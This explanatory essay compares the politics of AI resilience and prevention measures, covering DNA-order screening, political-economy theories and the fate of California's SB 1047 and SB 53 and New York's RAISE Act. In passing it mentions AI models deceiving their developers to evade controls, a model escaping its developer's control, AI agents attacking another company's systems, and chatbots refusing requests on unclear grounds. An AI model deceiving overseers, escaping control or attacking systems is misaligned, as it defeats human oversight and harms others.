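# Political tractability of resilience and prevention measures in AI governance

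## What are resilience and prevention measures, and what makes one politically tractable?

Governments can reduce harm from artificial intelligence through prevention or resilience measures. Prevention measures limit which AI capabilities companies develop, how fast they develop them, or who can obtain them, for example through a pause on training, a licence requirement or a ban on releasing a model. Resilience measures leave the models alone and reduce the damage that a given AI capability does, for example by patching software, stockpiling vaccines or making sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders.

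Climate policy has the same split, between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Jamie Bernardi, a researcher in AI governance, draws another comparison, with road safety, in the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising and cars got no slower. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

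Resilience has since been included in the main international documents on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, ends its chapter on risk management with a discussion of it, and the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a July 2026 statement of research priorities, devotes one of its four main parts to it. Whether governments enact and pay for resilience more readily than they restrict AI is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on which measures one counts as resilience and which as restrictions.

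### From a model to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws that line with a causal chain of five steps. Someone develops an AI capability. The capability diffuses, meaning that various users gain access to it. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and a wider impact follows. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on development and diffusion. These include prevention measures and safeguards that companies add themselves, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. "Adaptation" acts on use, initial harm and impact. A measure counts as adaptation only if it would lower the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

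The evidence is mixed, and still changing, on whether a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that those with AI were no more likely to complete the work than those with only the internet, though they tended to get further through the steps. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer.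 The laboratory result for mid-2025 models therefore offers little reassurance about newer ones.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, either by keeping the user from some resource that the plan requires or by a credible threat of punishment. Defence lowers the chance that the use succeeds in causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage after that. They leave some freedom in choosing which event to call the initial harm. If it is an outbreak that spreads beyond the first few cases, the options look like this (oversight, in the second row, comes from outside their scheme):

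| Kind of measure | In the pathogen example | What it changes | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The government forbids the release of models above a set level of biological skill, or licenses their users | Whether the novice can get the model's help | The developer, in lost sales; scientists and students who lose a useful tool |
| Oversight | The developer must test whether the model helps novices, and report the result | What officials and the public know before release | The developer, for the tests; the agency that reviews them |
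| Resilience (avoidance) | DNA companies check each order and each customer | Whether the novice can get the materials | DNA companies; laboratories, through prices and delays |
| Resilience (defence) | Health agencies run early-detection networks and trace contacts | Whether a release grows into an outbreak | Taxpayers |
| Resilience (remedy) | Health agencies stockpile vaccines and drugs | How many people the outbreak harms | Taxpayers |

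The argument for putting more effort into the lower rows starts with falling costs. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that applies to a fixed level of capability must therefore cover smaller and smaller developers over time, perhaps eventually private citizens. Safeguards also fail, since a small team can cheaply strip them out of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Restrictions can block legitimate uses too. A model that will not discuss virology, for example, is useless to a virology student. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that rules aimed only at the leading models of the day may stay workable for longer, and they propose adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

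One definition limits "resilience" to the capacity to adapt, so a resilient society can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses another definition and sorts measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Because legislatures vote on specific measures, such as a screening rule or a stockpile, rather than on a general capacity, it is useful to study the politics of each measure separately.

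### Oversight, the kind in between

Much AI legislation consists of oversight measures, which impose duties to disclose, test or report but neither restrict models nor harden anything. In 2025, for example, California and New York passed laws that require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). A developer can comply with all these duties and still release a dangerous model.

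The record in Congress supports the same conclusion. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) reviews 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025, largely in national security law. Most of the enactments commissioned studies, called for assessments, supported AI work or convened discussions about it, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Many of these provisions require nothing of developers, so they are too mild to count as oversight. Sorting all AI law into "restriction" and "resilience" would therefore misclassify most of it.

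A testing duty might require something like what the AI company Reflection did before releasing its model Beam. The company gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave material help, but acknowledges that the sample was small, that one participant was an outlier, and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. An oversight law could make such tests compulsory and set a minimum sample size. Keeping the model off the market if the novices did well would require a further, preventive rule.

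Test results can also support resilience. A health agency that learns early what a model can do has until the model's release, or until cheaper copies appear, to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Bernardi and colleagues accordingly recommend evaluations and incident reports as aids to adaptation. They also recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually, although this limits diffusion and so counts as capability-modifying in their own scheme. Because the categories overlap, measures have to be classified by what they directly do.

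### Why screening DNA orders counts as resilience

DNA-order screening counts as a resilience measure even though it aims to prevent attacks, because "prevention" here means limiting AI capabilities, and checking DNA orders doesn't change any AI model. The novice in the example can still get full instructions but fails to get the materials. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) notes that screening takes effect where a digital design becomes physical material. It works the same way against someone who learned from a textbook. Bernardi and colleagues would class it as avoidance, because it cuts off a resource that the plan requires.

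Whether an identity check is a resilience or a prevention measure depends on the industry. Checking customers who order DNA is a resilience measure, while checking customers who want a biology-capable AI model is a prevention measure because it limits who can obtain the capability.

A resilience measure can therefore be coercive. Under a mandatory regime like the one RAND describes, DNA companies would have to vet customers, keep records for years and report suspicious orders, and they would face inspections and penalties. Researchers would lose time to paperwork and false alarms. RAND assumes that checking the customer behind each flagged order costs €100, but notes that some companies put their cost at about $20. These sums are small compared with a research budget, but they fall on an identifiable industry that has reasons to object.

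### The stages of adoption

A measure is politically tractable if the institutions that exist are likely to enact it, fund it and enforce it at a useful strength. It helps to follow each proposal through five stages:

- **Introduced:** a legislator files a bill, or an official formally proposes a rule.
- **Advanced:** a committee or a chamber approves it.
- **Enacted:** it becomes binding law or policy.
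- **Funded:** an agency receives the money and staff to carry it out.
- **Enforced:** someone checks compliance and acts on breaches.

Most proposals do not become law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 144, or 12 percent, were enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only the 210 bills that could affect private AI development and deployment, of which 20, around 9 percent, became law or cleared the legislature. It found that most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment, and that lawmakers moved from broad frameworks towards narrower disclosure rules. These rates are meaningful only if one knows which bills were counted. There is far less data on later stages such as enforcement, though they determine whether anything changes. A DNA screening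 mandate with no inspectors, for example, would give companies that don't already screen little reason to start.

Executive orders skip the legislative stages, which makes them quick to issue and quick to revoke. The need for money and enforcement remains.

### How much resilience is enough?

"Useful strength" is hard to judge for resilience because there is no agreed way to measure it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) made the first serious attempt for AI. It uses indicators of a country's vulnerability (background conditions that leave it exposed), coping capacity (what it can do immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that lower risk over the longer run, such as DNA-order screening). The trial case was Australia, which ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting but did not require synthetic DNA to be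 screened before sale. Only 15 percent of its government entities met required cybersecurity practices in 2024.

Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score and could not say whether that is good or bad, because they had no baseline for adequate resilience and no comparable assessments of other countries. Some of the data were also thin. For example, the entry comparing Australia's emergency planning with a NATO standard includes a B-minus from Claude, apparently the AI model.

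Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, applied the same method to companies, testing it on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was best where resilience fitted the company's product strategy, as with defensive security tools. It was weaker on commitments that could be costly for the company, such as emergency shutdown obligations and redress for people harmed. The test covered only one company, and public documents show only what a company discloses, but the pattern is what one would expect if cost drives adoption. Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that shifts responsibility to people downstream. Governments can also misuse the term if there is no way to measure resilience, because they can then claim that almost anything they fund has built it.

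Adoption also doesn't show that a measure works, since a legislature may fund a public awareness campaign that changes nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. According to the report, individual parties also tend to underinvest in these measures because the benefits are so diffuse.

A measure can also be popular without becoming law, as DNA-order screening shows. According to the Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, the chemistry Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among those who publicly called on Congress to make screening mandatory. Members of both parties and two successive administrations had shown interest in a mandate. Yet in February 2026 the United States had no universal requirement, and experts estimated that 20 percent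 of orders went unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing a cheap, voluntary resilience measure with a costly ban does not show that resilience is easier to sell politically. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for work such as watermarking research and education campaigns. The fund required no vote and forbids nothing, so it is not evidence that Congress would pass a resilience law that cost AI companies as much as a ban on releasing their best model.

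RAND's European study models DNA-order screening at three strengths and shows how much a measure's benefit can depend on its legal form alone. It estimates a net benefit of €193 million a year from a voluntary code, about €1.1 billion if the EU made screening a condition of its research grants, and about €4.6 billion under a mandate for the whole market. The exact values deserve caution because they depend on guesses about rare catastrophes and a gift from Sentinel Bio helped pay for the research, but the ranking held when RAND reran the model with fresh random draws. On these estimates, the voluntary code delivers about 4 percent of the mandate's benefit. If the "screening" that won easy acceptance was the voluntary code, its acceptance is almost no evidence about the mandate's prospects.

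A fair comparison of resilience and prevention measures holds constant how much each costs and who pays. Mandatory DNA-order screening is comparable to a licence for AI models with dangerous biological skills if both cost industry a similar amount, and a voluntary screening code is comparable to a developer's voluntary promise to delay a release. Who pays matters as much as the amount. A levy on AI companies to pay for vaccine stockpiles would be a resilience measure, but it would probably meet much the same opponents as a licence.

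Real cases are seldom so closely matched. And if resilience measures tend by their nature to be cheaper, or to spread their costs thinly over taxpayers, holding cost constant hides a political advantage. A minister choosing among available policies cares about that advantage, whatever its source. But forecasting how resilience will fare once it gets expensive requires the matched comparison, because support based on low cost will not last when the cost rises.

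## Why might one kind be easier to enact than the other?

A measure's chances of enactment depend on how much it costs, who bears the cost, how many institutions have to agree, what rivals abroad do and whether anyone notices the benefit. Writers on regulation and AI policy have built competing theories on each of these factors, and some of the theories predict that prevention is easier to enact. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reports that the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose typology comes first below, thought a single explanation of regulatory politics about as useful as a single explanation of disease. This section presents the theories as six numbered predictions that the later evidence can test.

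### Prediction 1: Measures struggle when the losers are organised and the winners are not

Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorted policies by where their costs and benefits fall. Either can land on a small, identifiable group or spread thinly over the population, which gives four combinations:

- **Majoritarian politics:** both costs and benefits are spread.
- **Interest-group politics:** both are concentrated, so two organised sides fight.
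- **Client politics:** the benefits are concentrated and the costs are spread.
- **Entrepreneurial politics:** the costs are concentrated and the benefits are spread, so somebody (the "entrepreneur") has to rally the scattered winners.

To see where AI measures might fit, suppose that a lower risk of AI-assisted attacks would be worth $50 to each of 200 million people, or $10 billion in total. Suppose also that a government could reduce the risk this much in any of three ways, each costing $5 billion.

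| Measure | Who pays | Who gains | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on releasing AI models | 5 developers, $1 billion each | The public, $50 each | Entrepreneurial |
| Subsidised hardening | 200 million taxpayers, $25 each | 50 contractors, each with $100 million of new work; the public, $50 each | Client |
| Mandated hardening | 5,000 hospitals, $1 million each | The public, $50 each | Entrepreneurial |

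All three measures have the same net benefit, but a developer facing a $1 billion loss could consider it worthwhile to spend $50 million on lobbying, while hardly anyone would give up a day's work to secure $50. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to the big technology firms, which have far more at stake in a law governing their industry than any one voter does. The subsidy, by contrast, would be easier to enact because fifty contractors badly want it and most taxpayers will never hear of it.

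The hospital mandate is a resilience measure, but politically it resembles a restriction. Each hospital would lose a thousandth of what a developer would, but hospitals have influence as local employers, which developers mostly lack. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text built on Wilson's scheme, the American Hospital Association has about 5,000 member organisations, which are major employers in most congressional districts. Large technology firms have more money but employ few voters outside their home regions.

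Prediction 1 is therefore that subsidised hardening will pass most easily, while security mandates on hospitals and utilities will be about as hard to pass as equally costly restrictions on AI developers. This prediction would be false if legislatures regularly imposed expensive security duties on hospitals while rejecting cheap rules for AI companies.

The Princeton text ranks client politics as the most likely to be enacted, then interest-group politics, with the other two well behind. This ranking is a judgement, as the text offers no data for it. Resilience measures that involve no contractors may also do poorly. The text's example of majoritarian politics is asteroid defence, which nobody opposes but no organised group supports. An early-warning network for new diseases could be in the same position.

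The scheme is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, nobody may know who will gain or lose from a policy, a problem that the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised and that DeLong calls crucial. This is often true of AI, since a rule written for five developers may cover fifty as training costs fall. Second, politicians can change who pays. Franklin Roosevelt financed Social Security with a payroll tax so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions and would defend the programme. Because costs and benefits are so easy to change, *Assessing the Lay of the Land* instead sorts policies by whether each side is organised. Under that version, a restriction becomes easier to pass once its supporters organise, or once some large developers decide that a licensing requirement would keep out smaller competitors.

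### Prediction 2: Countries harden themselves before they restrain their own developers

A country that patches the software in its hospitals is safer whatever its rivals do, but if it stops training advanced models, it may lose business and military advantages to rivals that continue. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that restraint has to be global and verifiable because a catastrophically dangerous model threatens everyone, wherever it is built. States will probably accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are also holding back.

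Suppose there are two countries, A and B. Restraint costs a country $5 billion and cuts expected harm by $4 billion in each country. Hardening also costs $5 billion, but it cuts harm by $7 billion at home and does nothing abroad. Country A's net gains are then:

| Country A's choice | If B does the same | If B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Hardening | $2 billion | $2 billion |

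Joint restraint is the best outcome A and B can share. But if B restrains itself, A does better by carrying on, gaining $4 billion at no cost, and B can reason the same way. Hardening pays less than joint restraint but needs no treaty.

Uncertainty makes restraint harder still. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate policy in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Governments face a similar problem because nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic.

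Mengesha also gives a reason to doubt the second half of the prediction, that hardening avoids the problem. The benefits of resilience are spread widely, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity, so each organisation has a reason to wait for the others. Developers' own safety policies in fact concentrate on prevention, such as capability tests and conditions for release, and neglect joint plans for a crisis. Competition can also weaken these preventive commitments. Anthropic, for example, has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

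A national government can overcome free-riding at home with taxes or mandates, but there is no world government to do the same among states. Prediction 2 should therefore hold better in international talks than in domestic politics. It also applies only to restrictions whose benefit depends on rivals adopting them too. A ban on an AI product that harms its own users benefits a country even if no other country adopts it, and export controls on chips are meant to hold rivals back. Agreement may still be possible when a restriction does depend on rivals. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

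### Prediction 3: Restriction needs one decision, while resilience needs many

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restriction has the political advantage over resilience, although they prefer resilience. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI's unpredictable dangers compel governments to take "extraordinary" steps, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

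Kapoor and Narayanan give that word a definition with three marks. An intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it:

1. acts on anticipated harms rather than demonstrated ones;
2. limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a model that a criminal misuses;
3. bypasses normal government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers.

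An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Some resilience measures also have some of these marks. Mandatory DNA-order screening has the first two, since it guards against attacks that have mostly not happened and burdens companies that did not plan them. A licensing requirement for AI models would lack the third if Congress passed it after ordinary debate.

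Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), recommended resilience partly because people who disagree about AI's future could all accept much of it. Early-warning systems and better defences against known threats would help however AI develops. The 2026 essay explains why this broad acceptability has led to little action. Resilience requires a government to pass laws, allocate money, get agencies to cooperate, build early-warning systems, and quickly get information and help to the organisations that need defending, including schools, hospitals and small businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this because it has been weakened by veto points and procedures that accumulated over decades. Even on transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support, there had been no concrete federal action.

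Restrictions look simpler to enact than resilience measures. They are called "tractable" because the executive can act alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry. They also have few targets. Prediction 3 is that restrictions on AI companies will arrive sooner than resilience programmes, and by executive action, while resilience programmes will stall even where nobody opposes them.

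The argument is much stronger for enactment than for enforcement. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that nonproliferation, meaning restrictions meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, would delay that spread by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the frontier. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and paid access to capable ones, probably through licences. Such controls may not last. Courts and officials eventually rolled back US limits on encryption software, for example. An executive order can be revoked even faster. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's order on AI in its first week.

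The contrast also depends on the resilience measure. A president can sign a single order requiring federal agencies to patch their own systems, much as he can order a restriction. The theory does fit protecting thousands of hospitals and water utilities that the federal government does not run.

### Prediction 4: Neither kind earns credit for harm that never happens

If a release ban or a well-run screening system stops an attack, the public sees nothing. The drawbacks are visible and usually come first. Politicians would have little reason to spend money or make enemies for either kind of measure, so both would probably get too little support until something goes wrong.

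Politicians may neglect prevention even when voters are rational and aware of the neglect. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet re-elect them at very high rates. The model does not show that real electorates behave this way, and *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) found robust majority support for disaster prevention in surveys.

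Resilience measures are somewhat easier to enact because governments can also get credit for their other benefits. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends proposals that also serve a government's other goals. Using AI to develop vaccines could reduce the danger from engineered pathogens and would appeal to a minister who cares mainly about innovation. Better monitoring of AI capabilities would interest national-security officials. Such benefits are harder to find for a pause or a release ban, although a government might present one as protecting jobs or keeping technology from an enemy.

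Once a restriction exists, regulators have a different incentive from politicians. Wilson observed that officials dread a visible catastrophe. DeLong gives the example of officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, who fear approving a drug that turns out to be harmful more than they fear the deaths of patients whom a drug still awaiting approval might have saved. An agency that licensed AI models would probably be cautious for the same reason. Licensing could therefore be hard to enact but, with a willing agency, strict in operation.

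### Prediction 5: Incidents open short windows for proposals that are ready

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard account of "policy windows" in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it as three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A window opens when the streams come together, so that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Attention soon moves on, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anyone has used them. Solutions therefore have to exist before a window opens.

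Disasters can create an opportunity to pass legislation. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such "focusing events" differ a great deal in their effects. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on cleaning up spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. An AI near miss that left no visible damage might also have less concrete results than a visible disaster.

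An AI incident may help restrictions more than resilience measures. Mengesha reports that many researchers think strict and costly measures will become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Whittlestone suggests drafting regulation now that has no chance of passing today, so that it is ready when one occurs. Restrictions can also take effect faster, since a government with the legal power can suspend a model within days, while training hospital security staff takes years. Opponents know that attention fades, and *Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes how they usually respond to a shock by calling for more study.

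Spending can also move quickly. Asterisk argues that a crisis can overcome congressional inertia, and its examples are two large spending laws passed during the pandemic, the American Rescue Plan Act and the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. And the oil-spill legislation dealt with cleanup, which is closer to resilience than to prevention.

Legislators will most likely respond to the most visible cause of an incident. If a model breaks out of its developer's control and does damage, they will look at the developer. If criminals use several models to shut down a hospital, the hospital's old software is an equally obvious target for legislation. Prediction 5 would fail if serious incidents didn't change either kind of measure's chances of passing, or if the measures that passed afterwards were mostly new ideas.

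### Prediction 6: People would rather charge the maker of a risk than tax everyone

Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on AI companies "morally satisfying", because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risks. With a publicly funded stockpile, taxpayers pay for risks they had no part in creating. Restrictions should therefore be more popular than tax-funded hardening, at least where people accept that the developer is at fault.

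That condition will often be disputed. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer is one step removed from the harm, which is the second of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that limiting people's freedom based on controversial beliefs needs more justification than funding defences does. It cites the fight over California's AI safety bill, whose opponents included scholars and advocates of progress as well as companies protecting their interests. In the authors' experience, many of the scholars and advocates objected mainly that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. This is testimony from participants in the debate, but it suggests that a restriction can lose support on principle as well as through lobbying.

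A levy on AI companies to pay for resilience could test the prediction. If voters like the levy as much as they like a release restriction, they are drawn to charging the companies. If they still prefer the restriction, they want to limit the technology itself.

### Incentives against both kinds

In *The New AI Policy Frontier* (2025), the AI-policy writer Anton Leicht gives a broader reason for past failures. He argues that early AI safety advocates failed in most of their policy attempts because they wanted a few powerful systems kept under close control and underestimated the opposition to this. Developers wanted to deploy quickly, governments wanted their national industries to stay competitive, armed forces were expected to want models that would not refuse orders, and customers disliked chatbots that refused requests on unclear ethical grounds.

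This supports prediction 1's account of organised losers and widens it, since the losers include parts of the government. The essay does not examine each failed bill, so it cannot show how much each of these forces mattered. Leicht also concedes that the early proposals had one advantage, since there are many precedents for regulating a technology centrally and in advance.

Leicht sees three obstacles to newer, decentralised proposals, which would spread economic and political power by building AI that assists workers and giving citizens more say over institutions. Competition favours AI systems that work without people. Citizens may prefer comfortable transfers to a constant struggle to keep up with machines. Governments are reluctant to give up central control over an important technology.

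Decentralisation overlaps with resilience but is not the same thing, and not all the obstacles to decentralisation apply to resilience. Patching a hospital's computers does not require a government to give up control or a company to build a less autonomous product. The third obstacle may even help prevention, because a licence gives officials control they would otherwise lack.

### Where the predictions conflict

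Predictions 1 and 3 disagree most about subsidised hardening. Under prediction 1, it should pass easily because contractors want it and taxpayers barely notice the cost. Under prediction 3, it should stall because too many bodies have to act. If a subsidy with no organised opponent still went unfunded or unspent, that would be evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Both theories could be right about different institutions. Legislatures might reject restrictions because developers lobby against them, while presidents might impose them because they can act alone.

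Predictions 1 and 6 give opposite forecasts for restrictions on developers. One implies that a bill should fail because the companies' losses are concentrated, and the other that it should pass because the companies are unpopular. The outcome may depend on how much attention the public is paying. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* acknowledges that politicians will serve an unorganised public when they expect it to become angry enough to vote on an issue. Restrictions would then be more likely to pass in an election year after a bad incident than in quiet years. Polls alone cannot show which prediction is right, because a popular bill that has not yet passed is consistent with both theories.

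Predictions 2 and 3 conflict when a president restrains domestic developers while foreign rivals continue. Collective-action theory predicts that a president is unlikely to do this, even if the paperwork is simple. If it does happen, what the restriction covers will matter. A government might restrict a model's public release but keep the model for its own agencies, which would give up much less to rivals than halting its development.

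The two kinds of measure may also affect each other over time. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions later. If so, new restrictions could result from neglected resilience, and a reader who simply counted the enacted measures of each kind would mistake them for a sign that policymakers prefer restrictions.

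## How did US legislatures respond to proposals to restrict AI development?

The California and New York legislatures both voted to forbid companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In both states, the governor kept the ban from taking effect, and the resulting laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. Congress has enacted neither a ban nor reporting requirements. Its main bills on frontier models were still in committee in December 2026, five months after AI agents from OpenAI attacked another company.

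### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's bills on frontier models. The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was mainly meant to prevent "critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

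Three of its duties limited what companies could do, or prepared the way for limits:

- Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control.
- The developer could not release the model, or put it to practical use itself, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
- Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

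The other duties concerned oversight and required developers to publish a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to the large models' basic functions. He also worried about innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener had told KQED that the dangers were "not science fiction at all", since people were already trying to do the kinds of harm that the bill addressed. After the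 veto, he complained that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's June 2025 recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The Office of the Governor of California presented the law as good for business as well as for safety in its press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

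Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain very well why he rejected it but signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 has the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore misses the small, specialised models that he said might be dangerous, and it takes no more account of where a model is used. In his defence, a crude threshold does less harm when crossing it means publishing a document than when it can keep a product off the market. But that defence depends on how strict the duties are, which is what changed most between the two bills.

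### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned the biggest AI companies from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Its sponsors had by then given up some of their earlier demands. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had included independent audits and whistleblower protections.

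Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's AI safety bill unless its entire text was replaced with California's law. City & State (2025) called her proposal a "complete rewrite", though legislative leaders won back some of their provisions. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the deployment ban, which had been law for about three months but never applied to anyone because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

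| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checks on large computing customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safeguards against catastrophe | Yes | Only those in the developer's own plan | Yes | Only those in the developer's own plan |
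| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

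*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the audit and the whistleblower section among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed, but the text the legislature passed in June 2025 contains neither.

### What the surviving duties can do

Both laws require a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. If a company's plan rules out releasing a model that can help a novice make a virus, and the company releases one anyway, the state attorney general can sue. However, the company chooses the limit and can change it. If it does, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike SB 1047, neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans.

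SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, SB 1047 set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a plan and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

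The definition of an incident also narrowed, which probably matters more than the longer deadline. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly require a report when somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If agents broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but under the laws that replaced it, the requirement could depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer.

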